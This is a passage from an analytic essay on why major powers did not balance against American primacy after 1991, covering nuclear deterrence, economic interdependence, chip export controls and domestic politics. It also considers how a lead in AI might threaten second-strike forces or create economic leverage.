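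The condition is this strict partly because the simplest version of the model assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that real rivals would be much less sure. They might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would want to use it against them. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage and, if it can, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then a quarter as large, so it can tolerate a p of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

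A rival may also expect to catch up, and then reassurance only has to last until it does. Weak measures could be enough for that, especially in combination. Patell and Guest suggest steady diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Congress would need to word such a law carefully, because a 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat expected to last more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over in a day and involve no soldiers.

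Although uncertainty can help, it can also lead a rival that cannot see inside American laboratories to suspect that the advantage is closer than it is. Some gestures of restraint could deepen that suspicion. If the Pentagon suddenly promised never to strike first with AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that the United States was about to acquire them. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk for several of their proposals.

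The institutional bargain that Ikenberry described would also be harder to repeat. He thought that a leader binds itself because it expects its lead to shrink, and that a leader confident of staying ahead has much less reason to do so. A government that expected AI to give it a permanent advantage would have that confidence, so the best time for it to accept limits is while it still doubts that it will win.

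Patell and Guest argue that restraint deserves comparison with alternatives such as deliberately keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries, but they do not claim it is the best policy. Other American researchers took up related ideas in early 2026. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argued for restraint in a piece for CSIS, and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND wrote about how to promote stability on the way to superintelligence. In another RAND piece, Dave Frelinger and Karl Mueller argued that the United States needs a "rideout" strategy for the transition to AI that can match people at most mental work.

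## Did nuclear weapons make balancing unnecessary?

A government that distrusts the leading state can still feel safe if it can respond to an attack by destroying that state's cities. Russia, China, France and Britain all had nuclear weapons when unipolarity began. If those weapons guaranteed their survival, these countries had little reason to match American fleets and armies.

### Security without a balance

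The argument starts from the same premise as structural realism, that states balance in order to survive. Before 1945 survival depended on relative strength, because a state that fell too far behind could lose a war and disappear. A state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could still retaliate after an attack, can survive without matching its rivals' strength. An invader might defeat its army but lose its own capital, and no conquest is worth that loss. This is true whether the invader's army is twice or ten times as strong, so the weaker state can let the gap in conventional forces grow. It can also protect itself without allies, so it doesn't have to wait for a coalition to form.

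In 2000, Waltz thought China might already have a second-strike force, which he counted as nuclear parity whatever its size. By his count, China had five to seven DF-5 missiles, which could hit almost any American target, and a dozen or more DF-4s, which he thought could reach the west coast. These missiles burned liquid fuel and could not move, so they were vulnerable. But Waltz doubted that the United States would attack them and risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if China had a few more missiles than Washington knew about.

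He had the details wrong. The DF-4 had a range of about 5,500 kilometres, too short to reach Seattle, and American intelligence put the number of DF-5s at about 20. His reasoning still holds with the correct figures. If American forces had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, they would have only a 36 percent chance of destroying them all (0.95 to the power of 20).

This is hard to reconcile with Waltz's own forecast. If 20 old missiles made China safe from the strongest state in the world, it is unclear why China had to balance American power. Craig (2009), in *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution*, argued that nuclear weapons greatly strengthen Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation that the American lead was too large to challenge. But he rejected their advice to prolong American primacy indefinitely, because it leaves the danger of nuclear war in place.

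Craig told E-IR, a website about international relations, that since 1945 no state has attacked a nuclear-armed one with the aim of threatening its survival. In his view even a small arsenal can deter American coercion, which is why Washington tries to stop other countries from acquiring one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but it has not attacked North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. (North Korea could also shell Seoul, so its bomb may not deserve all the credit.)

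In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2014) argued that whether nuclear weapons make balancing unnecessary depends on what the leader does. In his account, a nuclear-armed state will tolerate the leader's stronger conventional forces as long as the leader lets the state's economy grow and upholds the military status quo in the state's region. The state will build up its own conventional forces if the leader holds back its growth, which threatens its long-term survival, or tries to change the regional status quo in the leader's favour, which threatens its survival sooner. It will also do so if the leader abandons the region, because it then has to deal with its neighbours alone.

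Monteiro argued in his 2013 summary of the book that China had not balanced against the United States because its nuclear arsenal kept it safe and American policy helped it grow richer. Brooks and Wohlforth thought the obstacle was the gap in power between the United States and other states. If they were right, a narrower gap should lead to balancing, but Monteiro would expect little change unless American policy changed.

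### Germany, Japan and conventional arms

Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons, so the argument cannot explain why they did not balance. This is a large gap because Layne expected them to lead the return to multipolarity. Monteiro classifies both as minor powers because they could not deter an American attack, and accepts that this puts Japan in the same category as the island nation of Nauru. The American promise to retaliate on their behalf may deter Russia and China, but it offers no protection against the United States. Germany and Japan must have held back for another reason, such as distance, trust or the value of American protection.

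Michael Beckley pointed out in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a debate about Monteiro's book, that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. If a bomb were the obvious answer to American power, more countries should have tried to build one. Monteiro replied that the minor powers most hostile to the United States already had programmes by 1991. That is true of North Korea and Iran, but it doesn't explain why no other country started one afterwards.

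Russia and China have nuclear weapons, yet both have also built up conventional forces. Layne's main objection in the roundtable was that nuclear-armed states do not act as if their arsenals made them safe. The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing in tanks, ships and aircraft after each could destroy the other. India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Several books published since 2020 challenge the idea that nuclear weapons transformed world politics. Avey (2023) notes that they too start from the conduct of nuclear-armed states, above all the United States.

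Monteiro answered that Russia had good reason to arm, because NATO's enlargement changed the status quo on its borders. He did not deny China's build-up but, like Brooks and Wohlforth, considered it only regional. His answer about Russia is reasonable, but the one about China defends the theory by reducing what it explains, since few people expected China to have a global military by 2014 anyway.

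Glenn (2011), in *The flawed logic of a MAD man*, had made a better objection to Craig. He argued that nuclear weapons protect a state's territory, but that states also have secondary security interests, for which they still need conventional balancing. A Chinese threat to destroy Los Angeles over a disputed reef would not be believable, so China needs ships and missiles to contest the reef. Beckley went further, citing Avery Goldstein's view that China's leaders apparently think nuclear deterrence makes it safe to use conventional force. If so, nuclear weapons made regional arming more useful even as they reduced the need for a global balance.

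### After the United States stopped accommodating China

Monteiro thought the United States would most likely keep accommodating China's growth for decades. But in 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods, and in 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines used to make them. Monteiro's theory implies that China should have responded by building conventional forces beyond what its survival required.

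The evidence so far is mixed. China brought its third aircraft carrier into service in 2025 and has continued work on a long-range bomber, both of which would help it operate farther from home. But its first carrier entered service in 2012, while American policy was still accommodating, and its military spending has not grown as a share of GDP. A defender of the theory could fairly say that the controls have slowed some Chinese industries without stopping the country's growth, so China has not yet faced full containment.

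The sharpest change came in China's nuclear arsenal, which has more than doubled since 2019. The timing fits Monteiro's theory, because the growth followed the turn in American policy. But the theory also holds that China's small arsenal already guaranteed its survival, so a more threatened China should have bought ships and aircraft. Since China built more warheads instead, its government probably doubted that it had enough.

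### Could the United States have disarmed Russia?

China had some reason to doubt that its nuclear weapons made it safe. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006) argued that the United States was about to achieve "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.) American missiles had become more accurate, Russia's forces had decayed, and China's had hardly modernised.

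Lieber and Press simulated an American attack on Russia, the harder case, with the kind of model analysts had used during the Cold War to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. They found that a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime readiness had a reasonable chance of success, but that an attack on forces already on alert would probably fail. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a response on a website that follows Russia's nuclear forces, emphasised that the claim required the strike to destroy every launcher.

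The case that an American first strike could disarm Russia depends mostly on the assumption of surprise. An American president would be most likely to consider such a strike during a crisis, when Russia would already have sent submarines to sea and mobile missiles into the forests. The whole plan also couldn't be tested in advance. Even a 90 percent chance of success would be a terrible gamble, because a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

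The finding still weakens the claim that nuclear weapons had made Russia secure. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro himself counted "a chance at a splendid nuclear first strike" against Russia among the signs of American military superiority. If Russia's leaders also believed the United States had that chance, they could not have felt as safe as his theory requires.

Russia and China had begun to worry before 2006. In 2002, as the United States was leaving the treaty that limited missile defences, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said Russia would "do everything possible to counter these threats when they take shape". Russia has since rebuilt its warning radars and introduced new submarines and mobile missiles. China began deploying mobile missiles that could reach the United States, sent missile submarines on patrol, and by 2021 was building about 300 new silos in its northern deserts.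 Many of these programmes began before Lieber and Press published their article in 2006, so those were responses to improving American forces rather than to the article.

In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press described a very different China. They ranked it with the United States and Russia as a leading nuclear power, on course to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years.

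This arming partly supports the nuclear explanation. Russia and China spent heavily on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which costs far less than building a navy to match America's. But a country has to keep rebuilding its second-strike force to keep it secure as the leader's technology improves, and that is a form of internal balancing.

### What could AI find and destroy?

Nuclear weapons would not help against much of what an AI leader might do. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop a rival from taking over its markets or hacking its ministries. At most, a second-strike force would protect a state from conquest and from attacks as destructive as conquest. That protection would disappear if AI let the leader destroy the force.

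To undermine nuclear deterrence, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's weapons at nearly the same time. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 percent chance and three have a 99.9 percent chance, provided that their failures are independent. Extra warheads are much less useful against a submarine or a truck-mounted missile, because they will all miss if the attacker has the wrong location. AI could therefore do most to undermine deterrence by helping to locate these submarines and trucks.

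Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and the best missile submarines are hard to hear at any distance. After ten days at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere within about 2,200 kilometres of where it started, which in open ocean is an area of some 15 million square kilometres. Covering that area would take nearly 50,000 sensors, even if each could hear the submarine from 10 kilometres away.

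AI could pick out fainter sounds, combine readings from many sensors and steer underwater drones. Doubling the detection range to 20 kilometres would cut the number of sensors needed to about 12,000. But software cannot recover a sound that is too weak for the sensors to record. Underwater sensors also have trouble sending back their data, because radio waves and light do not travel far in seawater.

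Some submarines are easier to find than others. China's are noisier than America's and have to pass through narrow straits to reach the open Pacific. Britain usually keeps only one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy would need to find only that one and destroy the others in port. American forces often tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home.

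AI would probably help more in finding mobile missile launchers on land. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile launchers without a confirmed kill. Satellites now photograph the ground far more often, radar satellites can image it through cloud, and AI can search the images in seconds. A government with enough satellites might be able to follow a launcher almost continuously.

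Even a short gap in tracking would help the defender. A missile launcher on a truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, can end up anywhere within 20 kilometres. If each warhead would wreck a truck within 3 kilometres, covering that circle would take at least 44 warheads for one launcher. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but tunnels, decoys and attacks on the satellites would widen it. China and Russia have enough space to make such an attack very difficult, though North Korea has much less.

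A missile defence only has to stop the missiles that a first strike misses. If five survive and the defence has an 80 percent chance of stopping each, it has a 33 percent chance of stopping all five. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors to defend its territory against intercontinental missiles, and they have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests.

The hardest problem in missile defence is telling warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead. AI might detect small differences in temperature or movement, but the attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. The defender would also need more interceptors, which better software would not supply. In 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned defence that includes interceptors in orbit, and put its cost at $175 billion. At any given moment, most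 of those interceptors would be too far away to reach an attacker's missiles in time. A state leading in AI that could also automate its factories might be able to afford the extra interceptors, but its rivals would see it launching them.

A nuclear force that survives an attack is useless if nobody can order it to fire. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, so an attack on communications or warning systems may become practical sooner than a reliable way to find submarines at sea. But the networks that control nuclear weapons are usually separate from the internet, and an attacker cannot test its methods without risking discovery. Governments have also prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and Russia has a system for passing on launch orders after an attack has killed its leaders.

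These methods would be more dangerous in combination, because a strike that destroyed most of a rival's weapons and delayed its orders would leave fewer missiles for defences to stop. Small arsenals look vulnerable to a large lead in AI, but those of Russia and, increasingly, China would be much harder to eliminate. The leader would also be risking its own cities, because it could not test beforehand whether such an attack would work.

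### Fear without a first strike

Rivals have reason to arm as long as they cannot rule out that the leader could disarm them. Fear of this kind drove an American build-up around 1960. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

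A lead in AI would be harder to assess from photographs than a lead in weapons. A government without access to the leading laboratories would not know whether a new model could find submarines, and a submarine it ordered today might have to stay hidden until the 2060s. It would therefore have to prepare for what AI might do decades from now. The simplest precaution is to build more warheads and launchers, which a country can do without matching the leader's AI. China, for example, is short of advanced chips but already knows how to make missiles.

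Other precautions would be riskier. A government can plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land, which is known as launch on warning. It can also allow commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both policies make a first strike less likely to succeed but make a false alarm more likely to start a war. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launch on warning. A state leading in AI could provoke these changes years before it could disarm any rival, even if it never intended to try.

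In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) draws on the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for AI arms control between the United States and China, though he sees little sign of an agreement. The superpowers were eventually able to limit their missiles partly because satellites let each side count the other's silos. Satellites can also count data centres, but cannot show whether the computers inside are designing medicines or searching for submarines.

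## Did economic interdependence make balancing too costly?

Nuclear weapons can protect a country from invasion but not from losing its largest export market. After 1991 most major powers sold a great deal to the United States, kept much of their savings in dollars and relied on American technology. A government that opposed Washington put all of this at risk.

Economic ties may have discouraged balancing in other ways. Companies build advanced weapons from parts made in many countries, so a state that wants to make its own entirely at home has to pay much more or accept worse weapons. Since countries can grow rich by trading, they also have less to gain from conquest and less reason to fear that a stronger state will attempt it.

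### What China had to lose

In 2005 China sold the United States goods worth $243.9 billion, or 32 percent of its exports, according to Brooks and Wohlforth. China bought only 4.7 percent of American exports. The 32 percent is probably too high, because it divides an American import figure, which includes Chinese goods shipped through Hong Kong, by China's own export total. Chinese customs recorded about $163 billion, or 21 percent. Depending on the count, these sales equalled 7 or 11 percent of China's GDP, although imported components made up much of their value.

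China also held $819 billion in foreign reserves at the end of 2005. It did not publish how much of this was in dollars, but many outside economists thought the share was about 70 percent. If they were right, the assets that Washington might freeze were worth a quarter of China's annual output. China could threaten to sell its dollars, but heavy selling would have driven down the value of those it still held.

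Some countries depended on the American market far more than others. Canada and Mexico sent over 80 percent of their exports to the United States, Japan sent 23 percent, and Germany sent less than 9 percent. Fear of losing that market therefore explains Japan's restraint much better than Germany's.

Washington was also far more willing than other governments to use economic pressure. Brooks and Wohlforth count 117 cases of economic sanctions between 1970 and 1998, 62 of which the United States imposed on its own. They found that no state had used sanctions to change American security policy since the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74.

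These figures show what China risked, but they don't show that the risk restrained it. China kept arming, so trade can at most have discouraged an open confrontation. The American market has also become less important to China. It took about 15 percent of China's exports in 2024, according to Chinese figures. In 2025 American tariffs helped cut those sales by about a fifth, yet China's total exports grew.

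### Weapons that no country can build alone

Until recently, companies mostly traded finished goods and raw materials across borders. Multinational companies now divide production itself between countries, through foreign subsidiaries, subcontractors and partnerships with other firms. Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that this meant even the most powerful state could no longer stay at the forefront of military technology without relying substantially on foreign companies.

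Even the United States depends on foreign suppliers. Just before the Gulf War of 1991, several Japanese electronics firms refused rush orders from American defence companies because they did not want to break contracts with other customers. They delivered within a few weeks, after the Japanese government pressed them. A country preparing to oppose the United States could not expect that kind of help from Japan.

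Dispersed production does make balancing harder, but more so for some states than others. Brooks notes that partnerships between firms are mostly confined to North America, Western Europe and Japan, so they mostly link countries that were already American allies. China and Russia had fewer such ties to lose. They could also choose weapons that didn't need the best technology in every part, and some foreign parts reached them anyway. Ukrainian investigators have found American chips in Russian missiles built after the sanctions of 2022. Dispersed production therefore mainly hinders a state that wants to match the United States in everything.

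Brooks also argued that conquering an advanced economy is less profitable than it used to be. An invader that captured Taiwan's chip factories would soon need foreign spare parts, chemicals and software to keep them running. A great power would therefore struggle to use the profits of one conquest to pay for the next. This is also true of the United States, so rich countries have less reason to fear it.

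Land and minerals are easier to exploit by force. Brooks expected the new pattern of production to encourage peace among the great powers, but thought its overall effect on relations between developing countries was harmful. In a later book, *The Political Economy of Security*, he examined sixteen ways economic factors affect conflict, and found that factors such as trade sometimes promote peace and sometimes undermine it.

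### Trade that pays for a rival

Europe before 1914 is the usual example of the limits of economic ties. In 1913 Germany supplied almost half of Russia's imports and bought about 30 percent of its exports, yet the two countries were at war a year later. Russia had also allied with France against Germany in 1894, when Germany was already a major trading partner, so trade had prevented neither war nor balancing. Trade may even have made governments more anxious, because growing export industries raised wages and made large armies harder to recruit and pay for.

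Brooks could reply that Germany and Russia traded goods they could eventually replace, while modern producers depend on one another for parts that nobody else makes. The distinction is fair, but it implies only that breaking economic ties costs more now. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was its largest customer.

China is a different case because trade helped pay for its rise. Its exports grew from $762 billion in 2005 to about $3.6 trillion in 2024. This trade gave China a reason to avoid confronting the United States, but it also funded the means to do so later. Trade probably delayed China's open balancing and made it more formidable when it came.

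American primacy may itself have encouraged that trade, if an open world economy needs a dominant state to support it. *The Growing Rivalry Between America and China and the Future of Globalization* (2022) traces this idea to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who thought the world economy collapsed after 1929 because Britain could no longer stabilise it and the United States was unwilling to. If the idea is right, unipolarity helped produce the growth that is now eroding it.

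### Control of the hubs

Export figures don't measure the power that comes from controlling the routes through which money and information pass. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that as networks grow, most traffic comes to pass through a few hubs, many of them in the United States or allied countries. A bank, for example, joins the payment network that other banks already use, which makes that network more attractive to the next bank.

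A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every cell. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Doing either requires suitable laws and agencies. The United States, for example, could collect foreigners' data from its internet companies but had no good legal way to order those companies to cut a country off. The oil market has so many sellers that no government has comparable control over it.

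The power to cut countries off from an economic hub tends to weaken with use, because governments that see it used look for alternatives. If losing access would cost a country 100, and it sees a 2 percent chance of that happening in any year, its expected loss is 2 a year. An alternative that costs 5 a year to run is then not worth paying for. If the country sees the leader cut off somebody else and raises its estimate to 10 percent, its expected loss rises to 10 a year, and the alternative becomes worthwhile. The alternative also becomes more useful as more countries join it.

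In 1887 Bismarck stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, hoping to put pressure on Russia. Russia began to borrow in Paris instead, and within seven years it was France's ally. The French loans helped bring about the alliance, though Germany's refusal in 1890 to renew a treaty with Russia probably mattered more.

### Russia and the search for other ways to pay

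In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Western politicians discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries payment messages between banks. President Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia developed its own messaging system. China launched a system for cross-border payments in yuan in 2015, but it had announced the plan in 2012, before the threat to Russia.

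The threat became real in 2022, when the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and removed leading Russian banks from SWIFT. Russia had prepared by cutting the dollar's share of its reserves to about 11 percent, but it had put much of the money into euros and other allied currencies, which the allies froze too. The sanctions did not end the war, and the Russian economy returned to growth in 2023.

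Payments between China and Russia are still difficult. Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, reported that Chinese banks were checking transactions more strictly and using intermediaries because they feared American sanctions. A Chinese bank might be able to replace its Russian customers, but it might not survive losing access to dollars. Even in A7, a Russian system for settling foreign trade, 41 percent of settlements in 2026 were in yuan and 47 percent were in dollars or euros, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026).

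Outside Russia the change has been slower still. Sputnik also reported that in July 2026 the dollar's share of payments through SWIFT was 51 percent and the yuan's was 3.1 percent. The yuan's share had been 4.7 percent two years earlier. SWIFT's figures understate the yuan's use because they leave out some payments through China's own system. Hoffman (2026), in *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar*, cited data from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, showing that the yuan was gaining ground while the dollar remained dominant. China has also cut its holdings of American government bonds from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to about $700 billion in 2025.

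The United States would have more to fear from its allies, which control other important hubs and could build better alternatives. Europeans tried to build one in 2019, after Washington threatened to punish their companies for trading with Iran. Their payment channel, INSTEX, completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Most European companies preferred the American market to the Iranian one.

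### Who controls the chips?

The supply chain for AI chips has more chokepoints than finance. Brooks and Wohlforth cite the economist Theodore Moran's rule that dependence on foreign suppliers is dangerous only if four companies or four countries control more than half of a market. In the main stages of making an AI chip, they control well over half.

| Stage | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Design | American companies, above all Nvidia |
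| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) and a division of Siemens (Germany) |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker, using optics from Germany and light sources from California |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) and Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), which makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors |
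| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) |
| Rare-earth refining | China |

American export controls also cover some goods made abroad. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software needs an American licence if it is going to China, as the Compute Law Blog explains. But the United States still needs its allies' cooperation, because the Netherlands and Japan could sell China chipmaking machines that the United States will not. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023.

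The American controls, which began in October 2022, allowed the government to refuse almost any request to sell advanced AI chips to China. A year later it restricted more kinds of chip-making equipment and extended those controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2026 Washington partly eased its policy and began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, subject to strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

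Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, reach that threshold by the rule's measure. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

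The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned operators. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), announced it with a promise to promote "the global adoption of American technology". The licence requirement conflicts with that aim. Washington wants Malaysia and Brazil to build on American chips, but the requirement is a reminder that it can withhold them, and the exemption favours American owners in both countries. China has had a stronger reminder. Farrell and Newman noted that it reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, and later controls have given it more reason to make its own.

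### China's counter-leverage

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery. The United States spends well under a billion dollars a year importing them, so they hardly appear in measures of trade dependence, even though a car factory has to stop if it can't get the magnets.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. China responded in October with controls on five more rare earths. It also placed controls on some foreign goods containing Chinese material, a method the United States had long used for chips. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea,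 both governments suspended their autumn measures for a year. China has since extended its pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

China did not give up its leverage. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences remain in force for the seven metals, which include dysprosium and terbium, both important in missile magnets. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, but still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users.

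Brooks and Wohlforth thought that other states depended too heavily on the American economy to use economic pressure against American security policy. In 2025 China used such pressure and won a concession. They were right that China needed the American market more than the United States needed China's, but China's control of one essential input mattered more.

This leverage also weakens over time. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute, Japan invested in an Australian supplier and over the next decade or so cut its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. Japan's experience suggests that such efforts take a decade or more, so both powers will keep much of their leverage for years. Wyne (2022), in *The Evolving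 Geopolitics of Economic Interdependence*, expected the United States and China to increasingly see their economic ties as a vulnerability but find them very hard to undo.

### Would dependence on a leader's AI deter opposition?

A country whose hospitals, tax office and army relied on another country's AI services would be exposed to both effects that Farrell and Newman describe. The provider could see much of what officials asked and which documents they gave it. Michael Hayden, a former director of America's National Security Agency, once called surveillance through American technology companies a "home game". The provider could also end the service within minutes, whereas a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has.

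Such dependence would probably deter a country with no good substitute from open opposition, because losing the service could stop much of its government from working. But it would also give the country a strong reason to prepare a substitute. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

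For now, a fallback AI system is fairly cheap for a government with enough chips, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones. Many governments could use American AI for most purposes and keep a second system ready, much as phones receive Galileo and BeiDou signals as well as GPS. A longer American lead would strengthen deterrence by making the fallback much worse than American AI. Governments that expected such a lead would also be more reluctant to become dependent on American AI.

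The threat of losing American AI would hardly deter China, the state most likely to balance against the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, so Washington cannot threaten to withdraw them. Chip controls have also reduced the amount of American technology China could lose, and they give it more reason to replace what remains. Dependence on American AI is more likely to restrain Germany, Japan or Brazil, none of which was preparing to arm against the United States.

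## Why do states that feel threatened hedge or fail to respond?

Distance, trust, nuclear weapons and trade gave governments sensible reasons not to oppose the United States. But a government can see a danger and still fail to respond, because its leaders quarrel, its citizens refuse to pay or it fears losing power at home. Layne came to believe that internal problems had held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. If so, he and Waltz may have been right that states were under pressure to balance, and their only mistake was to expect that states would do it.

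### Schweller's four obstacles

Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, an article that he expanded into a book two years later, calls such a failure underbalancing. A state underbalances when it does too little against a dangerous aggressor that it cannot appease, even though its own efforts are essential to stopping that aggressor. Structural realism treats each state as if it were a single person looking after its safety. Schweller thinks few states behave that way, and he names four things that determine how close they come:

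- elite consensus: whether leaders agree that there is a threat, how serious it is and what to do about it;
- elite cohesion: whether lasting divisions of party, religion or ideology split the leadership;
- social cohesion: whether citizens feel that they belong together;
- government vulnerability: how easily the government could fall.

Consensus and cohesion among the elite mainly affect a state's willingness to balance. A divided society or a weak government makes it harder to raise the money and soldiers that balancing requires.

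France in the 1930s lacked all four strengths. According to *Unanswered Threats*, a review by Luke Herrington in E-International Relations, some French leaders thought Hitler was bluffing, and others thought that only the threat of war would stop him. A third group saw the danger but would have let Germany have Eastern Europe in return for peace in the West. Class and ideology divided both the leadership and the public. Many conservatives feared communism so much that they opposed an alliance with the Soviet Union, the partner best placed to threaten Germany from the east. The prime minister changed 35 times between the wars. When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France had a caretaker government and an election seven weeks away. Its generals would not act without a general mobilisation, which the ministers did not dare to order.

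Schweller also compares France before and after 1898. Between 1877 and 1898, republicans resisted military spending partly because they feared a stronger army would help royalists and the Church return to power. Those groups then lost influence, the economy grew quickly, and France balanced against Germany more effectively. This is a better test than the 1930s, because the country and its main enemy stayed the same. But France took its most important step against Germany, the alliance with Russia, in 1894, when Schweller considers it too divided to balance well.

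Underbalancing is also easy to diagnose once war has started. McKay Stangler, in another review for E-International Relations, was not persuaded by Schweller's answer to this objection. In the 1930s, for example, Britain favoured fighters and anti-aircraft guns over an army that could fight in France, which Schweller counts as a half measure. That choice looked disastrous in May 1940, as the German army overran France, but by September the fighters had helped to save Britain from invasion.

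The theory could still make predictions if scholars measured the four variables beforehand. They could, for example, count how often governments fall or measure how far the main parties disagree about a rival. They would also have to establish, without relying on hindsight, that the rival was dangerous.

### The candidates of the 1990s

In Schweller's sense, a state can underbalance only against a dangerous aggressor, so failing to balance against the United States counts as underbalancing only if the United States is one. He wrote in his book that other major powers may not balance against a unipole because they are too weak and, more importantly, because they believe their own well-being depends on the unipole's. So even Schweller did not think domestic politics was the main reason no coalition formed against the United States. His variables can still help identify which governments wanted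 to respond and could not.

Russia best fits the explanation that domestic problems keep states from balancing. In January 1996 President Yeltsin replaced his pro-Western foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, with Yevgeny Primakov, who wanted a multipolar world. But the economy had shrunk by about 40 percent since 1990, the government could not collect its taxes, and the army was losing a war in Chechnya, inside Russia's borders. Yeltsin then dismissed four prime ministers between March 1998 and August 1999. Russia's leaders wanted a counterweight to American power, but the state could not pay for one. The economic collapse also made Russia less powerful, however, so structural realism would also predict less balancing from it.

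Japan's constitution renounces war and says the country will never maintain armed forces, though governments have read it as allowing forces for self-defence. Public opinion made them cautious even about that. Japan contributed about $13 billion to the Gulf War of 1991 but sent no soldiers to fight. These constraints mostly kept Japan from fighting beside the United States, and there is little sign that they suppressed a wish to oppose it. Japan's leaders increasingly agreed on siding with Washington. In 1994 Tomiichi Murayama, a Socialist prime minister, accepted the American alliance that his party had opposed for decades.

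German restraint was partly a promise to other countries. In the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification, Germany renounced nuclear weapons and limited its forces to 370,000 troops. Until the Constitutional Court ruled on the matter in 1994, many German politicians thought the constitution barred combat missions outside NATO's territory. In 1999, as this restraint eased, Germany fought on the American side, and its aircraft took part in the bombing of Yugoslavia.

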